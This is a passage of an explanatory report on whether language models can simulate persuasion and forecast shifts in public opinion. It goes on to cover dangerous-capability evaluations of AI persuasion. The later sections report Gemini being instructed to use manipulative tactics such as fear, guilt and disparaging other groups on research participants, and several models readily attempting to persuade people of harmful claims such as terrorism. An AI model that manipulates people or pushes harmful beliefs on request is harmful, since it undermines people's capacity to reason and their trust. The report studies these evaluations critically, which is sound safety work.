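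A second test replaced GPT-5 with a naive persuader that gave no arguments and instead repeated one sentence on every turn, stating that the claim was true or that it was false. This moved the ordinary target 7.6 points further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, the simulated person initially rated government censorship of the internet at 3 out of 100. The rating stayed at 3 after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 92 after the repeated sentence.

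The researchers did not test the naive persuader on people, so there is no human figure for comparison. But someone who hears the same sentence four times seems more likely to be irritated than convinced. If so, this target failed to show resistance where a forecaster would most want it.

Simulated targets may also resist persuasion because of the language model's own bias on an issue. Moore and colleagues tested a version of the simulated target that had extra information about related beliefs. Its support for restoring voting rights to people convicted of serious crimes rose from 1 to 93 when GPT-5 argued in favour. When it started at 99 and GPT-5 argued against, its support did not change. A real opponent and a real supporter might also differ in how far they move, but a gap this large more likely reflects the model's bias.

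### A simulated listener with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues built an alternative that stores the simulated person's beliefs outside the language model, in a *Bayesian network*. This is a set of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the probability of others. To build a network, one language model proposes four beliefs related to the claim and how they influence it. A second model estimates how likely each combination of beliefs is, and the researchers' software removes unsupported links.

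Each turn of the conversation then has three steps:

1. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate points. It scores how relevant each point is to each belief, how strongly it supports the persuader's goal, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A fixed formula updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes the listener's reply to fit the updated beliefs.

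For each point, the formula first calculates a force and a direction:

force = φ × *r* / 3

direction = 2 × (*p* − 0.5)

Here φ is how strongly the point's style appeals to this listener, *r* is its relevance to the belief, and *p* is how far it supports the persuader's goal. Both *r* and *p* range from 0 to 1. A positive direction multiplies the weight on the belief by 1 + force × direction, and a negative direction divides it by 1 + force × |direction|.

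Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that short videos damage people's attention. The listener would put the chance that social media make people stupid at 80% if sure that the videos do this damage, and at 20% if sure that they don't. The listener's current belief that social media make people stupid is therefore 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%.

The persuader, who is arguing for the claim, now cites a study on short videos and attention. With φ = 2, *r* = 0.75 and *p* = 1, the force is 0.5 and the direction is 1, so the multiplier is 1.5. The weight on "videos damage attention" rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the weight on "they don't" stays at 0.6. Both weights become 0.5 when rescaled to add up to 1. Belief in the claim rises to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50%, and the language model replies as someone who is now undecided.

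The network did much better than ordinary targets on some tests and hardly better on another:

| Listener | Human-likeness score | Extra movement with the naive persuader | Replay error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | −6.9 points | 0.1429 |
| Ordinary language model | 64.7 | +7.6 points | 0.1454 |
| Language model told about the network | 64.2 | +9.8 points | 0.1450 |
| Real people | 80.0 | not tested | 0.1507 |

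The persuaders' ranking also depended on the listener. The naive persuader ranked first or second out of six against the two language-model targets, ahead of most of the leading models in the test, but last against the network. Safety tests that use simulated targets could therefore be misleading.

The replay error measures something closer to a forecast. The researchers started each simulated listener with a real person's beliefs, ran the conversation, and compared the result with that of another real person who started with similar beliefs. The error combines mistakes about the main claim and the related beliefs. The network's error was 0.0025 lower than the ordinary model's, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues call this result a "pilot signal" because the gaps between the listeners are small and there were few human outcomes to compare them with.

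The network seemed far more human to the judge but was barely better at predicting people's final positions. The climate simulations similarly gave realistic answers but poor estimates of effects. The judge's scores are uncertain because the paper reports 50 conversations from each source but lists only 32 in the human group it names, and because the judge rated the network slightly above real people.

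The last row of the replay column shows the error from using one person's outcome to predict another's. All three simulations have a lower error, but a very crude forecast could too. If final beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 for everyone would be off by 25 points on average, while guessing the belief of another person chosen at random would be off by 33.

The network also has no mechanism for reactance. Each simulated person responds to only one of logic, emotion or authority. An appeal to authority can leave a listener unmoved but cannot annoy them, even though appeals to the speaker's credibility were associated with less persuasion among real people. A belief moves away from the persuader's goal only if the language model classifies a point as working against that goal when it splits up the message. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out trust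 between the speakers and threats to a listener's identity.

### Resistance that emerges and resistance in the prompt

A simulated listener may resist because the model has learned how people react to pressure, or because the researcher wrote the resistance into the prompt. Only the first kind of resistance would be a forecast. If the researcher writes in the prompt that a person gets angry when given orders, and the simulated person then gets angry, the model has followed an instruction.

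*Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues, 2025) provides the best hint of resistance emerging on its own. Over five rounds, one model tried to persuade another to eat less meat. The listener played either a progressive young woman in a city or a conservative older man in the countryside, with 200 conversations for each. In every round the listener reflected on the conversation, answered a questionnaire and then replied.

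The older man's intention to eat less meat fell during the first rounds and began to rise after about the third. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that the fall could be a backlash and cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern in people. They describe no rule in the prompts about resisting pressure, but they designed this persona to be hard to persuade.

The simulation had no comparison group that talked about something else, so the fall could have causes other than the persuasion. A model may, for example, play a conservative character more strongly as the conversation goes on, whatever the topic. The fall was smaller in the two smaller models. A better test would give the same persona a respectful appeal and a pushy one, without mentioning reactance, and compare the difference in its responses with the difference found in a randomised experiment on people.

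With all three models, both personas became more willing to eat less meat as the conversation continued. This later rise is just as important for forecasting. Ahnert and colleagues warn that chatbots are built to be agreeable, which may make persuasion look more effective than it would be with people.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, doubt that ordinary role-play can produce this kind of resistance reliably. They argue that reactance which grows over several turns needs explicit rules. Their simulation, PersuArena, therefore gives each listener a hidden profile with one of four sources of resistance:

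- a firmly held belief
- a threat to the person's identity
- dislike of pressure
- mixed feelings

The design also specifies that orders and repeated arguments should increase resistance, and that a tactic the persuader has used more than twice without progress should permanently stop working. Trust should be easier to lose than to gain.

One of the 120 test scenarios involves a hospital doctor who helped develop an older method of detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A manager has to persuade him to replace the method before an inspection. The manager's best real argument is that the hospital could lose an important status if the doctor refuses. But according to his profile, any hint of an administrative motive will make him escalate. If he does, that shows the model can play the part, but it isn't a prediction of how real doctors behave.

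The rules in PersuArena are text in the prompt, and the model playing the listener applies them by rereading the conversation. It doesn't keep a running score for anger or trust. The same rules can therefore produce different amounts of resistance in different models. A persuader that Liu and colleagues had trained won full agreement in 52% of conversations when Qwen3-14B played the listener, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

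The researchers report that listeners' openness to the persuader fell on at least 15% of turns for every persuader they tested, as evidence that the listeners don't simply become more agreeable. This figure includes no listeners with an ordinary role-play prompt, so it doesn't show that the rules were necessary. It also doesn't show that people would react at the same moments, because the study had no human participants. The researchers present PersuArena as a training environment and don't claim that it matches people.

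In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play a court that heard evidence from historical London trials in three rounds. When the prompt included an equation for how the court should change its mind, large models followed it approximately, while small ones often failed to. Without an equation, the large models behaved roughly like ideal reasoners, who move in the direction of the evidence, so they are unlikely to show backfire by default.

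One of the equations mixes the belief that the evidence justifies with some other reference belief:

new belief = χ × reference belief + (1 − χ) × justified belief

The weight χ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a person thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true, and the evidence should raise this to 60%. If χ is 0.8 and the reference is the person's own starting belief, the result is 36%, so the person is stubborn but has not backfired. If the reference is 10%, perhaps the view of a group they identify with, the result is 20%, which is a backfire because it is below their starting belief. A researcher can write either version into a prompt, but must then decide in advance who will backfire, which is what the forecast was supposed to predict.

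Older research tested whether models themselves show reactance. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) told 20 models that they had been free to choose how often to do something, then listed its harmful consequences. They recommended doing it responsibly in one version of the prompt and demanded that the model stop in another. The model then chose how much to continue, from 0% to 100%. A model that chose 40% after the recommendation and 50% after the demand would score (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2 for reactance.

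Reactance ranked 25th of the 30 biases in the test by average score. The test covered only models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The result is also weak evidence of how well models can forecast reactance in people, because a model that doesn't defy orders could still predict that a person would.

### Similar scores for real and simulated listeners

Simulated listeners look more lifelike in *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models persuade people with particular personalities. Each listener plays a detailed profile that includes personality and speaking style. To check these listeners, the researchers had five people describe themselves and then debate a persuader model in 50 conversations. Simulated listeners with the same profiles debated the same persuader. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored each conversation on a nine-point scale.

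| Judge's score for the persuader | With people | With simulated listeners | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the conversation | 7.85 | 7.50 | 0.50 |
| Tailoring to the listener | 4.81 | 4.47 | 0.48 |
| Persuasive effect | 4.94 | 4.77 | 0.45 |

The scores for persuasive effect are close, and the simulated listeners were slightly harder to persuade than the real ones, which is evidence against the view that simulated listeners always give in. The profiles may explain why this result differs from that of PersuasionTrace, where the ordinary targets were given only a starting belief. Detailed personas also reduced the overreaction to news frames in the experiment by Bang and colleagues. However, Han and colleagues did not try a naive persuader, so their listeners might have failed that test too.

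The check involved only five people, who contributed about ten conversations each on average. If all 50 conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.45 would run from about 0.20 to 0.65. The true uncertainty is larger because conversations with the same person are not independent. Some of the correlation may also come from the topics, since a position that is hard to defend will be easy to shift whoever holds it. The check covered only debates, although the benchmark also includes psychological counselling and everyday requests.

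Another weakness is that a judge model scores the effect from a transcript, without the person's own report of what they believed before and after. Someone who politely concedes a point while privately resenting the pressure could receive a high score. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, also generated the simulated listeners' replies, so it was scoring its own output.

The judge's scores matched real outcomes well on debates from Reddit, where users mark replies that changed their minds. In pairs of debates, one that persuaded the user and one that did not, the judge scored the persuasive debate higher 96% of the time. But the judge could read the user's actual response, which may have made the outcome obvious.

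Han and colleagues then removed the user's final response and had a simulated listener write it instead. The judge's success rate fell to 67% with a profile of the user and 61% without one, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated responses had lost most of the information about whether the real person had changed their mind. This test also can't show whether a model can predict backfire, because it counts both users who held firm and users who became more opposed as unpersuaded.

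## Simulated populations and forecasting questions about real events

A rally is a shift in opinion across a whole public after a real event, so a simulated conversation with one listener can't produce it. Two other kinds of test come closer to showing whether models can predict rallies. In one, researchers feed years of news to simulated populations and compare the results with real trends. In the other, models estimate the probability of future events in forecasting tournaments.

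### Twenty years of news about China

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing International Attitudes*, simulated American attitudes to China from 2005 to 2025. They combined survey respondents with profiles from X to make about 2,000 personas, and ran each simulation with 50 of them. These simulated people, usually called agents, carry their opinions from one step to the next. Each simulated year has four steps:

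1. Each agent sees 50 headlines from that year's news about China and picks five articles to read.
2. The agent compares the articles with its existing views. If they conflict, it can change its view, find a reason to keep it, or treat the matter as less important.
3. The agent updates a score for each topic in the articles, such as politics or technology.
4. The agent rates China from "very unfavourable" to "very favourable", as in a yearly poll by the Pew Research Center.

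The agents became far more negative about China than real Americans did. With GPT-4o, their yearly average differed from Pew's by a mean of 28.9%. The error fell to 14.3% when a second model criticised the articles beforehand, pointing out missing context and weak arguments. For the Chinese model Qwen3-14B, the error ranged from 24.9% to 51.0% depending on the procedure, even though the news and the real public stayed the same.

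GPT-4o's simulations followed the slow decline in American attitudes fairly well. Sukiennik and colleagues also counted how often the simulated trend changed direction in the same way as the real one. Across four versions of the procedure, GPT-4o matched eight downturns in the right year and 15 within a year either side, while Qwen matched 10 and 17. Both models matched far fewer upturns, which suggests they may be poor at forecasting rallies.

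Even the downturns are weak evidence of foresight. A series that went up or down at random each year would match about 25% of real turns in the right year and 69% within a year of it. Qwen also matched downturns almost perfectly in a version that swapped China and the United States in the articles, where its agents were reacting to bad news about the wrong country. Their average attitude in that version was the least accurate of all.

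The prompt also made it difficult for agents' opinions to stay stable, because it told them that they could not keep the same score for a topic covered in the articles. Real people often read the news without changing their minds. They also often don't read it at all, but every agent had to read five articles about China each year.

Yearly steps are also too long to capture a rally. George H. W. Bush's Gulf War rally began and ended within 1991, so a simulation that polled its agents every January could have missed it.

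### A quarterly simulation driven by major events

*Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 agents in quarterly steps from 2021 to 2025. Each quarter, all the agents learn of the same major events, such as the May 2025 agreement to cut tariffs. Each agent also chooses 24 articles from a random pool of 100, then posts about them or replies to others. Agents who respond to the same article form a group and see some of one another's reactions. GPT-4o-mini then updates each agent's attitude to China on a scale from −10 to 10.

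The full simulator was off by 0.58 points on average, compared with 1.50 for the best of eight rival methods. The researchers also removed parts of it and changed the number of agents:

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Full simulator, 100 agents | 0.58 |
| No discussion between agents | 0.92 |
| No major events | 1.24 |
| No events or articles | 1.50 |
| Full simulator, 200 agents | 1.50 |
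| Full simulator, 500 agents | 1.33 |

The major events clearly helped, but doubling the number of agents made the results worse by as much as removing all the news. In a survey, by contrast, more respondents make the result more reliable. Zhu, Yao and colleagues suggest that larger groups interact in more complex ways and become more polarised. The paper gives only one result for each version, so 100 agents may also just have happened to suit this series.

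The simulator cut the average error by more than 60%, but the largest gap between the simulated and real series by only about 20%, from 2.0 points for the best rival method to 1.6. The paper measures this gap after aligning the two series as closely as possible. The largest gap matters more than the average error for forecasting sudden shifts. Another of the paper's measures stretches the series in time before comparing them, so errors in the timing of a shift count for less.

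A bigger problem is that the real series comes from a Tsinghua University database that scores relations between China and other major powers rather than public opinion. Relations can improve after a summit while ordinary Americans think no better of China.

To match a series like this, a model mainly has to tell good diplomatic news from bad. That skill would not be enough to predict a rally like the one after the September 11 attacks, because a simulation that turned bad news into lower ratings would have predicted a fall.

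Neither China study compared its simulation with the simplest forecast, that opinion would not change from the previous step. Much of the period came before the models' training cutoffs, so their training data may have covered how relations and opinion developed.

### Why simulated publics agree or polarise

When agents talk to one another, the result often depends more on the model and the instructions than on the public the agents are meant to represent. Some simulated publics move towards agreement, while others split into camps.

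Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. In each step, one agent tried to persuade another, which could move one place towards the speaker's opinion, move one place away or stay put. One set of simulations started with opinions evenly spread.

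Nearly all the agents came to agree with whichever statement they were discussing, whether it was that the ship remained the same or that it had become different. Only the wording had changed, and the agents had no new facts. A simulated public like this could rally behind a president or turn against one depending on how the researcher phrased the question.

The two models reached agreement in different ways. Mistral 7B agents readily accepted arguments for the statement but usually resisted arguments against it. Llama 3 8B agents accepted almost any argument, and those who agreed with the statement always moved towards a speaker who strongly disagreed.

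Agents' opinions can become less varied even when the agents don't interact. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 agents a range of positions on abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections, with equal numbers on each side. They ran each simulation twice, once with the agents reading one another's arguments and once with each agent seeing only its own earlier text. After ten rounds, the variance of opinion had fallen by 44% among the isolated agents and by 70% to 86% in the groups, depending on who could read whom.

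The groups' positions became more extreme on average, and in 53 of 108 group runs every agent with an opinion ended up on the same side. This happened even though about half of the agents had instructions to give more weight to information that supported their existing beliefs.

A simulated group whose agents all ended up on one side would be a poor model of Americans during the Iran war, when most Republicans but very few Democrats approved of Donald Trump. The simulation would show either a huge national rally or a collapse in support.

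Changes to the procedure can preserve some disagreement. In one version, Fadel and colleagues hid the agents' identities, reminded the agents of arguments that had almost disappeared, and asked for each answer twice with the arguments in a different order. An agent changed its position only if both answers moved the same way, or if a later exercise in arguing the other side persuaded it. The number of runs in which every agent with an opinion took the same side fell from 53 to 5.

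The researchers also cite earlier simulations in which agents moved towards the scientific consensus by default but split into groups when the prompts gave them a confirmation bias. In other simulations, networked agents polarised and clustered with like-minded agents. These results are hard to use as forecasts. If a researcher can produce either unity or division by changing the instructions, the outcome is little evidence of how a real public would react, unless the researcher chose the instructions using other events and fixed them in advance.

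The simulations by Cau, Fadel and their colleagues used small open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. Leading models may continue to hold different opinions for longer, but that needs testing against real groups.

### Live forecasting tournaments

Direct forecasts avoid the problems of simulated conversation, and the best AI systems are now very good at them. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses "dataset" questions about future values in regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

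The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute had earlier extrapolated, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that parity would come in November.

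The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and adjusts the scores statistically because the newer models have answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". The company has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

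Systems also receive the current market price when they answer market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August reliably beat that price, after allowing for the number of tests. A system could therefore score well by staying close to the market. This would be little help with an unexpected attack, because a price set the day before would not reflect it.

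Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots", with a team of ten professional forecasters who forecast at the same time. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
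| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reported the latest score on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' lead over AI systems was far too small to be statistically significant, although the top four individual forecasters were all human. A ministry can now use an AI system to forecast an ordinary political event roughly as well as a team of experts would.

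That doesn't show that the systems can predict a public reaction. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which ask how one event would change the chances of another, among the field's remaining challenges. A rally forecast made before a war is conditional because it has to estimate approval both if the country attacks and if it doesn't, and only one of those estimates can be checked.

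### How tournaments score questions about polls

A tournament usually turns an approval rating into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the president's approval will be at least 45% on 31 March. ForecastBench grades such forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.64 if it is yes, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

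The threshold can hide whether approval rose or fell. If approval starts at 37%, a rally to 44% and a fall to 30% both count as "no". A numeric question is better because forecasters have to spread probability over the possible ratings and score higher for putting more of it near the actual result. Bots did slightly better than the professionals on numeric questions in Metaculus's spring tournament, but only 21 of those questions were suitable for the comparison.

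The published results from these tournaments don't include a separate score for questions on approval ratings, polls or support for a war. ForecastBench divides its results into dataset and market questions. Metaculus includes politics, elections and geopolitics among its topics but breaks down its spring results by question format. A system could be excellent at forecasting share prices and poor at forecasting approval, and the overall score would not show the difference.

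Some benchmarks do focus on opinion, but not on how it changes, for example after an event. In *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang asked models to predict how users of Reddit and the Chinese site Weibo had voted in online polls. The best models' predictions were fairly close to the real vote shares.

### The strength of a no-change forecast

Public opinion usually changes so slowly that the last poll is a very hard forecast to beat. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures a prediction's accuracy by how many real people a pollster would have to survey to match it. For 44 questions repeated in weekly polls, the previous result, typically 12 days old, was as accurate as a survey of 286 people. Models simulating the public without seeing that result were only as accurate as surveys of 18 to 86 people.

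Six models then received the earlier result and its date, and predicted the next result. On average, their predictions moved each answer's share by only about one percentage point. Claude Fable 5.2's forecasts were worth 390 respondents, significantly better than repeating the old result, while the other five models showed no clear improvement over it. This is modest evidence that a leading model can anticipate small movements in opinion, but most of the weeks were ordinary, when cautious adjustments are sensible.

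Caution can also come from the prompt. The standard instructions for Metaculus's own bots include the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is good general advice and would have worked for the Iran war, when Trump's approval did not rise, but it would have failed badly in September 2001. A bot that follows it may therefore be right about Iran without being able to predict rallies.

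### A fair test of rally forecasts

No one seems to have published a test of whether language models can predict rally effects, either for the 2026 Iran strikes or for earlier crises. The closest work is a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. According to SuanNi in *Can LLMs Predict Real‑World War Outcomes?*, the researchers divided the 2026 Middle East conflict into 11 points in time and gave models only the news available at each one. They evaluated the models' reasoning about strategy, economic effects and political signals. The same method would work for approval ratings.

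For the Iran war, a fair test would use models whose training ended before 28 February 2026 and would give them no news from after the date of each forecast. It would ask for forecasts at several points, such as a week before the strikes, on the first day and a week later. The first forecast would have to be conditional on an attack. The last could take into account how opposition leaders had responded, which matters if rallies depend on those leaders' restraint.

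The forecasts should cover each party separately, since a forecast could have matched the national rise in Bush's approval in 2001 and still missed that most of it came from outside his party. They should also cover each week, because a model may predict the initial rise but miss how quickly it fades. Later shocks in the same war need separate questions. Ramsay and Gallagher report, for example, that Trump's approval began falling again in late July, after heavier fighting killed several Americans.

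Testers should compare polls from the same companies before and after the event, averaging several to reduce sampling error. They should also compare each model with at least two simple forecasts, one that assumes approval will not change and one that predicts the same "textbook" rally every time. In an invented example with five crises, only the last produces a rally, and the textbook forecast is always a rise of eight points.

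| | Crisis A | Crisis B | Crisis C | Crisis D | Crisis E | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change in approval | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +16 | |
| No-change forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Textbook forecast | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | 8.4 |
| Useful model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 | 2.0 |

The no-change forecast has less than half the average error of the textbook forecast, but it misses the only rally. The textbook forecast predicts that rally, but also four that did not happen. Neither forecast distinguishes the crisis that produces a rally from those that do not. The useful model does, although it underestimates the rally by six points. A test should therefore report a model's results separately for crises with and without rallies, as well as its average error.

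Language models could plausibly predict too much change in public opinion after an event, or too little. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates of how many Americans viewed the presidential candidates favourably with polls during the 2024 election. For Trump, some models' estimates swung widely, while GPT-4o's did not change. A model without recent news can hardly be expected to update its estimates, but one whose estimates stay fixed even when its prompt describes an attack would fail to predict rally effects.

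A model might make the opposite mistake and expect a rally whenever a president uses force, because people write much more about the Gulf War and September 11, the standard examples of a rally, than about crises that left approval unchanged. There were good reasons not to expect a rally in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Americans Are Skeptical About Operation Epic Fury* notes that earlier polls had found that Trump's foreign policy decisions had little effect on how the public saw him. Georgetown University's *Does U.S. Public Opinion Support President Trump on the War in Iran?* argues, in line with the opinion leadership explanation, that rallies need some support from leaders of the other party. But both pieces were published after the strikes, when it was already clear that no rally had come.

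Testers could check whether a model accounts for the opposition's response by varying that response, as in the experiment suggested earlier for simulated voters. If the model forecasts the same rise in approval whether or not opposition leaders back the president, it is probably repeating the textbook claim that crises raise approval. If its forecast changes, it has at least learned the theory that the rise depends on the opposition, though that theory can only be tested against real crises.

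One war is too few for this test, since a model that always predicted no change would have been right about Iran. Older crises would add cases, but the models' training data may include the outcomes. It would be better to keep a standing set of conditional questions for many countries. Every month, models would forecast each leader's approval four weeks after a border clash, a terrorist attack or the start of a war, and testers would score the latest forecast whenever one of these events happened. Collecting enough rallies could take years, but every forecast would be on record before anyone knew the outcome.

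## What this means for dangerous-capability evaluations of persuasion

Some tests of whether a model is dangerously persuasive use simulated people, so errors in simulating the public matter for AI safety as well as for campaigns. These tests are a type of *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which checks whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm. The fear with persuasion is that someone could use a model to manipulate many people cheaply, for example to influence an election.

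Some of these evaluations measure whether a model can change people's minds, while others measure only whether it will try when asked. So far, neither approach has revealed much about backfire.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on people

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published one of the most detailed evaluations so far. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as persuasion that gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting the facts. They tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The tests covered public policy, investments and dietary supplements, and each had three steps:

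1. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or preferred one supplement to another.
2. About a third of them read flip cards with arguments that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to push them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the instructions also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, they told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
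3. Participants gave their opinion again and could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

The researchers counted a belief as *flipped* if someone who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as *strengthened* if someone who was neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

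| | Flip cards | Gemini, given only a goal | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Investments: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investments: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Supplements: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Gemini was clearly more persuasive than the cards on policy and investments. On supplements, however, Gemini without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards. It strengthened the beliefs of 50% of people, compared with 58% for the cards, a statistically significant difference. It also flipped fewer beliefs, though that gap could be due to chance.

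The result shows only that Gemini was less persuasive than the cards. It is not evidence of backfire, because the cards pushed people in the same direction as Gemini and every group received a message. Participants in the supplement test found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable than participants in the other tests did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made the model less engaging.

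The cards were also unusually persuasive about supplements, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried them. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health, which is true in comparison with the cards. But when told to manipulate, Gemini flipped 55% of beliefs about supplements and 49% of those about policy, so the ranking of topics depends heavily on the comparison group.

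Gemini had less influence on what people did, significantly increasing only two of the six actions they could take. About 40% of people agreed to sign a petition after talking to it, compared with 34% after reading the cards, and about 61% invested a bonus payment, compared with 52%. It had no significant effect on donations, requests for financial or health advice, or willingness to pay for a trial of a supplement.

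Manipulating more often did not reliably make Gemini more persuasive. A language model checked Gemini's responses in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had been told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had not, yet Gemini changed almost as many minds without the instruction. The instruction did make Gemini significantly more persuasive on three of the other four measures of belief, but the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations.

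Gemini's appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in the intended direction, while speaking ill of other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information correlated with more. Reactance theory would predict the first pattern, because frightening or blaming people puts pressure on them, and people tend to resist pressure. But Gemini may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. The researchers also did not adjust these correlations for the number of tactics they tested, and the model that identified the tactics was right in only 57% of difficult cases.

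Results also varied by country. For example, Indian participants were more willing than those in other countries to act on policy and health topics, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A test on Americans alone would therefore be a poor guide to a model's effects in India.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

A company also has to decide how persuasive a model can be before it needs extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that it covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. King calls the threshold exploratory and says it concerns direct conversations between people and AI.

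Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company uses such thresholds. It runs "early warning" evaluations before releasing a new frontier model and sets an alert level that the model should reach before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches that level, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and the company prepares a response. If the model reaches the critical level, the company can release it only after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. In making that judgement, the company can consider whether rival models are just as capable and have few safeguards.

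The framework also has lower thresholds for less severe risks from weapons, such as biological agents, and from AI research. It has no lower threshold for manipulation, so a model that modestly changed many people's opinions could fall below the only manipulation threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation as one of four main areas of risk. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), the report found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but it found no evidence that the model was more successful.

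Kowal and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, dispute this reading. They note that the odds of flipping someone's belief more than doubled on average compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the experiment was too small to show whether the increase was real. They consider a real increase the most likely explanation.

The absence of a significant difference does not show that two models are equally persuasive. Suppose an old model reverses the beliefs of 40 out of 100 people, and a new one reverses those of 50 out of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point decrease to a 24-point increase.

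*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for this situation. The company decides beforehand how large an increase in persuasiveness would be harmless, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If it set the limit at five points and the two models were equally persuasive, it would need about 2,100 people per model to have a 95% chance of ruling out a larger increase.

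### Testing whether a model will try

Kowal and colleagues instead measured whether models are willing to persuade. They give a model a claim and a person's initial opinion, tell the model to persuade the person, and check whether it tries. The claims range from harmless preferences about food to support for terrorism. In results published in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of clearly harmful claims, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35% of cases.

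The results depended partly on the set-up. When the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, including one that described the exercise as research, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75%. In a comparison of settings, the rate fell from about 90% to 25% when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were less cautious on other topics and still tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories at least 80% of the time.

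A test of whether a model is willing to attempt persuasion doesn't need a realistic listener, because nobody has to be persuaded. But it can't show whether the attempts would succeed. Someone who hears an argument for terrorism may well be disgusted and trust the speaker less. Kowal and colleagues reply that even a small success rate could cause serious harm, and that it would be unethical to measure that rate on real people. That is a good reason for models to refuse such requests, but it doesn't show how persuasive the models are.

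### OpenAI, Anthropic and the European Union

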